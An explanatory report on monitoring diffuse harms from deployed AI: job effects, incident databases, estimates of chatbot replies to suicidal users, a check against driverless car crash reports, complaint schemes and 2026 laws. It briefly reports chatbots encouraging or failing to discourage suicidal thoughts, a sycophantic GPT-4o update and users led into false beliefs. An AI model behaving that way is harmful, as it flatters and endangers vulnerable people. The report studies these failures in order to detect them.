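In the first case, AI eliminated 12 jobs for every 100 young workers. In the second, it moved about five people into less exposed occupations and eliminated no jobs, although some of them may like their new work less. The observed gap is the same in both cases. It would also stay the same if uncertainty about AI had led every employer to hire 5 percent fewer young people, because a loss common to both groups cancels out.

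None of these figures includes older workers, who make up more than 90 percent of the sample. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no sign of widespread job losses.

### Telling the explanations apart

Some employers will order staff back to the office while using more AI. If remote work is the main cause, junior hiring should recover at those employers, and if AI is, it should keep falling. Jobs with high exposure to only one of the two can also help separate their effects. Bookkeeping clerks have relatively high AI exposure but do work that is hard to do from home, while family therapists can work remotely and have relatively low AI exposure. However, there are few such occupations, and other changes affect some of them, as online banking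 does for tellers. If interest rates are responsible, cheaper borrowing should revive junior hiring even at firms that use AI heavily.

The most direct evidence would come from linking payrolls to records of which firms adopted AI, when, and for which tasks. An effect of AI should appear after adoption and mainly among beginners whose tasks the software took over. But firms choose when to adopt, and some may buy AI because they already plan to shrink. A supplier could solve this by releasing a new tool to its business customers in random order, but that would measure only the effect on those customers' own hiring. To measure the effect on total employment, researchers would also need frequent national employment records, with ages and occupations, that show whether the young people those firms no longer hired found work elsewhere.

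## Public reporting systems and access to data, 2020 to 2026

Payroll and hospital records let researchers study a few kinds of harm in detail, but most uses of AI leave no comparable record that outsiders can examine. Two databases built mainly from news stories come closest to a general public record. The AI Incident Database opened in 2020 and takes articles, court filings and social media posts from volunteers. Its editors decide whether each submission describes a distinct event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses an LLM to sort clusters of news stories into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and irrelevant material.

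By 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, Isaak Mengesha and colleagues describe how the way each one collects incidents affects its total. The OECD's software processes news in four-day windows, so it can count one death as two incidents if a court hearing is reported months later. It also fails to filter out articles about general trends. The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates, but it depends on what a small number of people happen to read. Its 123 named contributors supplied 84 percent of all submissions.

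A harm must pass six steps to enter either database. Someone must notice it, recognise that AI played a part, and make a record. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If each step had a 90 percent chance of success, about half of harms would get through, but at 50 percent fewer than 2 in 100 would. A shocking chatbot reply that spreads on social media passes easily. Mengesha and colleagues contrast it with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

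These steps determine one of the three quantities that a raw incident count combines, as the first section explained:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × chance that a harm is recorded.

If the chance of recording a harm stays constant, it cancels out when an analyst compares two years, which is why Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than totals. But that chance can change quickly. Once a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide has made headlines, reporters look for similar cases.

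### Separating harm from use

Mengesha and colleagues begin with a *monitoring question*, which fixes who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. They then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods. They use an authoritative source if one exists, and otherwise combine partial sources or ask experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, they give no estimate. Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate, and the directions in which the rate and the exposure are moving determine the trend:

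| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

When the evidence is too weak to show either direction, the trend is unclassifiable.

Their main example is the number of conversations in which Americans seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. An LLM searched the AI Incident Database and found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both entries for 2024 concerned individual suicides, so the harm count was 2. For 2025 the harm count was between 10,014 and 110,025, an apparent increase of more than 5,000-fold. Six of the 12 entries concerned individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and three described safety tests in which chatbots had given dangerous answers. The remaining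 three were general reports, and two of them supplied almost the entire count. One covered OpenAI's statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other covered chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

The OECD monitor had 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general reports, one suicide remained for 2024, and three cases with a harm count of four remained for 2025.

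These figures are only lower bounds, so Mengesha and colleagues built a separate estimate from company data. They calculated that the number of Americans using any chatbot in a given week rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15 percent of these people had a relevant conversation each week, the share OpenAI had reported for ChatGPT. They inferred from OpenAI's published tests of its models in difficult conversations about suicide that about 60 percent of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

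| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an undesirable response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

They conclude with medium confidence that the trend is Mitigating. Chatbots became safer per use, but use grew so fast that the total number of bad responses still rose. In simulations that allowed for errors of up to a factor of 2 in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, the trend was Mitigating in 58.6 percent of runs, Unclassifiable in 31.6 percent and Escalating in 9.8 percent.

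The calculation is a clear improvement on counting news stories, but it contains less independent evidence than it appears to in the table. The harm figure is the exposure figure multiplied by OpenAI's rate of undesirable responses, so the fall from 60 to 33 percent comes entirely from one company's tests of its own models. Google had not released comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026. If other companies' chatbots handled 40 percent of these conversations in 2025 and had not improved, the overall rate would still have fallen, but only to about 44 percent. The exposure trend is less reliable, because OpenAI published the 0.15 percent figure only once, in October 2025, and the calculation applies it to both years, so it would miss any change in how often users talk about suicide.

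The outcome measured is also what the chatbot wrote, not what happened to the user. Better responses may well have prevented some deaths, but the estimate cannot show this. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that a full analysis would subtract any harm that chatbots prevent. They also say that when a harm is too diffuse or private for anyone to report, as in this example, researchers need surveys and company data instead of incident reports.

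### A test against compulsory reports

Self-driving cars are a rare case in which an incident database can be checked against a nearly complete record. Companies that test autonomous vehicles on California's public roads must report every collision to the state within ten days and their vehicles' mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the collision reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports a month. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12. Shifting the database counts to allow for slow news coverage raised it only to 0.20, which could be due to chance.

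They also used each series to assign every month to one of six phases, ranging from a harm that nobody has yet observed, through rapid expansion, to one that is rare and under control. To measure how well the two sets of phases matched, they used Cohen's *kappa*, which corrects for agreement that would happen by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

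Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two forecasters each predict rain on a random 90 percent of days, they will agree on 82 percent of days (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but kappa will be 0 because all of that agreement is due to chance. The database and the state's reports put a month in the same phase 15.3 percent of the time, and chance alone would have produced 9.7 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062, which is barely better than chance.

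Much of the mismatch comes from empty months. In the database, 54 percent of months fell in the phase for harms that nobody has observed, and in the state's reports none did, so the two could agree at most 46 percent of the time. In the other months they agreed about a third of the time, compared with roughly a fifth expected by chance. The comparison also has flaws that probably lower the agreement somewhat. The database series appears to include crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, which the state's reports would not cover. Abraham and colleagues also give the overlap as 85 months, although their dates span only 74. But driverless car crashes are the kind of event that makes news, so a database built on news should perform better on them than on biased credit scores.

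Mileage figures let researchers calculate an incident rate as well as a count. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of incidents in the database stayed flat, while the number per mile driven appeared to fall, although the fall could be due to chance.

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can get more information from a database than a formula can. They read the entries and picked out Waymo's first Californian incident in 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. They found that these events marked some of the most important changes in risk. But they had presumably already seen the official figures, so a fairer test would give the database to experts who had not.

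### Complaints, usage figures and corrections

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes that anyone affected by a particular AI system should be able to report a bad experience with it, and that whoever runs the scheme should look for patterns in the reports and act on them. Because the reports all concern one system, they can reveal how it tends to fail, which is harder to see in an incident database that mixes events from many systems. If a hospital used AI to write up consultations, for example, its doctors' reports might show that the software often makes mistakes about medicines that patients take on a schedule.

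Dai and colleagues' best evidence for public reporting is the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, because users identified within days a problem that OpenAI's own tests had missed. They also point to VAERS, the American system for reporting reactions to vaccines. Doctors first noticed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in individual patients after Covid vaccination, and later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the added risk was largely confined to younger men. Collecting complaints is not enough by itself. The American consumer finance regulator passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that came from patterns in those complaints.

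The main weakness is that some people are more willing to report than others. Suppose a fifth of a bank's loan applicants belong to a minority but submit two fifths of the complaints about unfair refusals. Their complaint rate is 2.7 times everyone else's. If the analyst can safely assume that minority applicants are at most twice as likely to complain about the same treatment, the bank must be treating them worse. If they could be three times as likely, the bank might be treating everyone alike. Dai and colleagues suggest either building such assumptions into the analysis or checking a sample of reports, but neither helps when victims don't know they have been harmed. The Claude users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave those conversations unusually high ratings, so they were unlikely to report them.

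*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments collect data on how many people use each AI system, in which industries and regions, and for what purposes, and link this to incidents and other outcomes. Britain's statistics office already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and British law allows it to compel businesses to supply information. The strongest argument for the proposal is that it would provide the missing user counts needed to calculate rates of harm. With such data, Mengesha and colleagues would not have needed to infer the number of American chatbot users from web traffic. Usage data also doesn't depend on complaints, so a regulator might discover, before any applicant had reason to complain, that many employers were screening CVs with the same few systems.

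Aggregate figures are a poor basis for attributing harms to AI. Stein and colleagues suggest that combining them with economic indicators and surveys would let governments infer causes. But if junior hiring fell fastest in regions where companies used the most AI, those regions might also have the most remote work, and a better count of AI use would not separate their effects.

*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes recording routine professional use of AI in a standard form. Each time a doctor, lawyer or loan officer consulted an AI system, software would fill in eight fields. These cover the task, the AI's recommendation and its reasons, how serious a mistake would be, how well the answer fits the institution's policy and the available evidence, whether the professional overrode it, and what replaced it. For example, a system might recommend refusing a mortgage because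 the applicant has been in her job only briefly. The recommendation fits the bank's policy, but the evidence that short employment predicts default is weak when income is stable. The low evidence score prompts the loan officer to challenge the answer, and the record keeps both the original and the correction.

Such records would include successes as well as failures, so an institution could calculate how often a type of recommendation goes wrong and compare models on the same task. There is not yet evidence that the method's scores predict what happens to patients or borrowers, which Tempest-Walters leaves to later research. Another LLM assigns the scores, and it may miss the same errors as the system it is judging. Tempest-Walters would require the scoring LLM to agree with human experts at a kappa of at least 0.61, but experts can miss those errors too. The care-management algorithm that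 underestimated Black patients' needs would probably have passed, because its predictions of cost were accurate, they matched the health system's policy, and the doctors who reviewed patients changed little. The method also would not cover people who use a chatbot at home, where no professional corrects it.

### What the law required at the end of 2026

Most of the laws concern incidents that a company can recognise and report. The table lists the main laws in Europe and the United States.

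| Law | Who must act | Main duty | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Collect and analyse data on a system once it is in use | Awaiting the high-risk rules |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents to national authorities | Awaiting the high-risk rules |
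| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Give approved researchers data for studying risks to society | In force |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of leading AI developers | Report catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of leading AI developers | Similar to SB 53 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

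The high-risk category includes software for hiring and judging creditworthiness. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Articles 72 and 73 can have little practical effect before those dates.

Reports under Articles 55 and 73 are unlikely to reveal a diffuse harm. Under Article 73, a provider reports an incident once it has established a causal link to its system or a reasonable likelihood of one. If a late-night assistant slightly raised the rate of insomnia among its users, nobody could establish that link for any one of them, and insomnia would probably not count as a serious incident anyway. Mengesha and colleagues add that the reports go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them. A pattern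 spread across several countries could therefore go unnoticed even if every company complied.

SB 53 is less relevant to harms that show up only across a population. It defines a catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. If a chatbot contributed to 500 separate suicides over a year, each would fall far below that threshold. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are both meant to address disasters such as an AI-assisted biological attack, so they would miss a small rise in a common outcome.

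Article 72 has more potential, because it requires companies to analyse data without waiting for an incident. A company that screened job applicants for 150 employers could compare acceptance rates by race for each position and find disparities that do not appear in the pooled figures. But it could concentrate on technical performance instead, because neither Article 72 nor the code of practice for general-purpose models specifies a method of analysis, according to Mengesha and colleagues. It would also see only its own decisions, so it could not tell whether everyone else was rejecting the same applicants.

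The Digital Services Act comes closest to allowing an outside investigation. Researchers can apply for non-public data to study systemic risks, including effects on mental health and on children. They might ask a video platform when it introduced a feature in different countries and compare teenagers' health before and after, but they would have to get the health data elsewhere. The law applies only to large platforms and search engines, so it would cover a chatbot only if the European Commission designated the service, or part of it, as one of these. It does not cover hiring software or medical algorithms.

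Unlike California's rules for autonomous vehicles, none of these laws requires companies to report both a full count of harms and a denominator. Such reporting works for collisions because they are easy to define and a company knows when one of its cars has hit something. A chatbot company does not know which of its users later became depressed, so a reporting requirement would have to include a way to find out.

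### Large-scale impacts in NIST AI 800-4

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, the NIST document introduced in the first section, imposes no duties. Rao and colleagues wrote it after three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. One of its six categories of monitoring is "large-scale impacts", where they list two gaps: the difficulty of logging harms spread over many people and the lack of settled measures of whether AI benefits people. Workshop participants also asked how anyone would know if an adverse event fell disproportionately on one group. One participant thought other fields could learn from finance, which has better-developed indicators of harm.

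The document describes the problem well, but its scope excludes much of what a solution would need. Rao and colleagues limit monitoring to an AI system and the components that interact with it directly, which keeps the subject manageable but leaves out social indicators and wider economic trends. The studies of college students and young workers found their signals in that kind of data. A company that monitored only its own system could meet every aim in the document without learning whether its users were sleeping worse or finding fewer jobs.

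### Privacy, secrecy and models that anyone can copy

Detecting a diffuse harm usually means linking a person's use of AI to their later health, income or education, and those links also make the data dangerous. Removing names offers limited protection. A record that a 15-year-old in a small town discussed suicide with a chatbot on a particular night could identify her to anyone who knows her. Rao and colleagues cite a similar warning that incident reports about AI agents could identify a user through the times and details of their activities. Workshop participants wanted to know whether children, patients or doctors were using a system, because the seriousness of a fault depends on who uses it, but collecting that information makes users easier to identify.

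Governments might also misuse the data. Stein and Dunlop (2024) warn in *Safe beyond sale* that official scanning of people's chatbot conversations would limit political freedom, especially where governments are becoming more authoritarian. Surveillance could also make the data less reliable. If people knew an agency might read their conversations, some would stop confiding in chatbots, and the recorded rate of distress would fall even if the actual rate had not changed.

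A partial solution is to send queries to the organizations that hold the data instead of pooling the data in one place, as the FDA's Sentinel system does. A chatbot company and a health service could in principle do the same and release only a table showing how many users and non-users were later admitted to hospital. They would still need permission to link each person's records across the two datasets, and a secure way to do it. Asking volunteers to donate their conversations avoids some of the legal difficulty, but volunteers may differ from other users in ways that affect the result.

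Companies have their own reasons to withhold data. Figures on use by industry or region could show competitors where to find customers, which Stein and colleagues accept is a real drawback. They also note that when governments have promised full confidentiality in return for safety data, commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety. Contracts with business customers can prevent a company from sharing activity logs even if it wants to. Rao and colleagues report that some participants think companies may hide information because it would be useful to society but damaging to them. An independent body could reduce these conflicts by holding the data and publishing totals, with a delay if necessary. It would need the power to choose the questions, since a company could leave out those whose answers would embarrass it.

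Open-weight models present a different obstacle because anyone can download their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and run them. A cloud company that hosts such a model may hold some usage data, but nobody does when people run it on their own computers. One workshop participant called these models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Abraham and colleagues compare Uber's self-driving cars with free software for making deepfakes (realistic fake images and videos of people). Uber suspended its tests at once after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Programmers had copied the deepfake software thousands of times before any authority took an interest, and no company could recall it.

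Researchers can only guess at the scale of deepfake use. Abraham and colleagues estimated it from the number of people who had bookmarked eight pieces of software on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Those bookmarks measure interest among programmers, not the number of fake videos made. For privately run models, researchers can still survey people about what they use and compare their later health or income with that of people who use something else or nothing.
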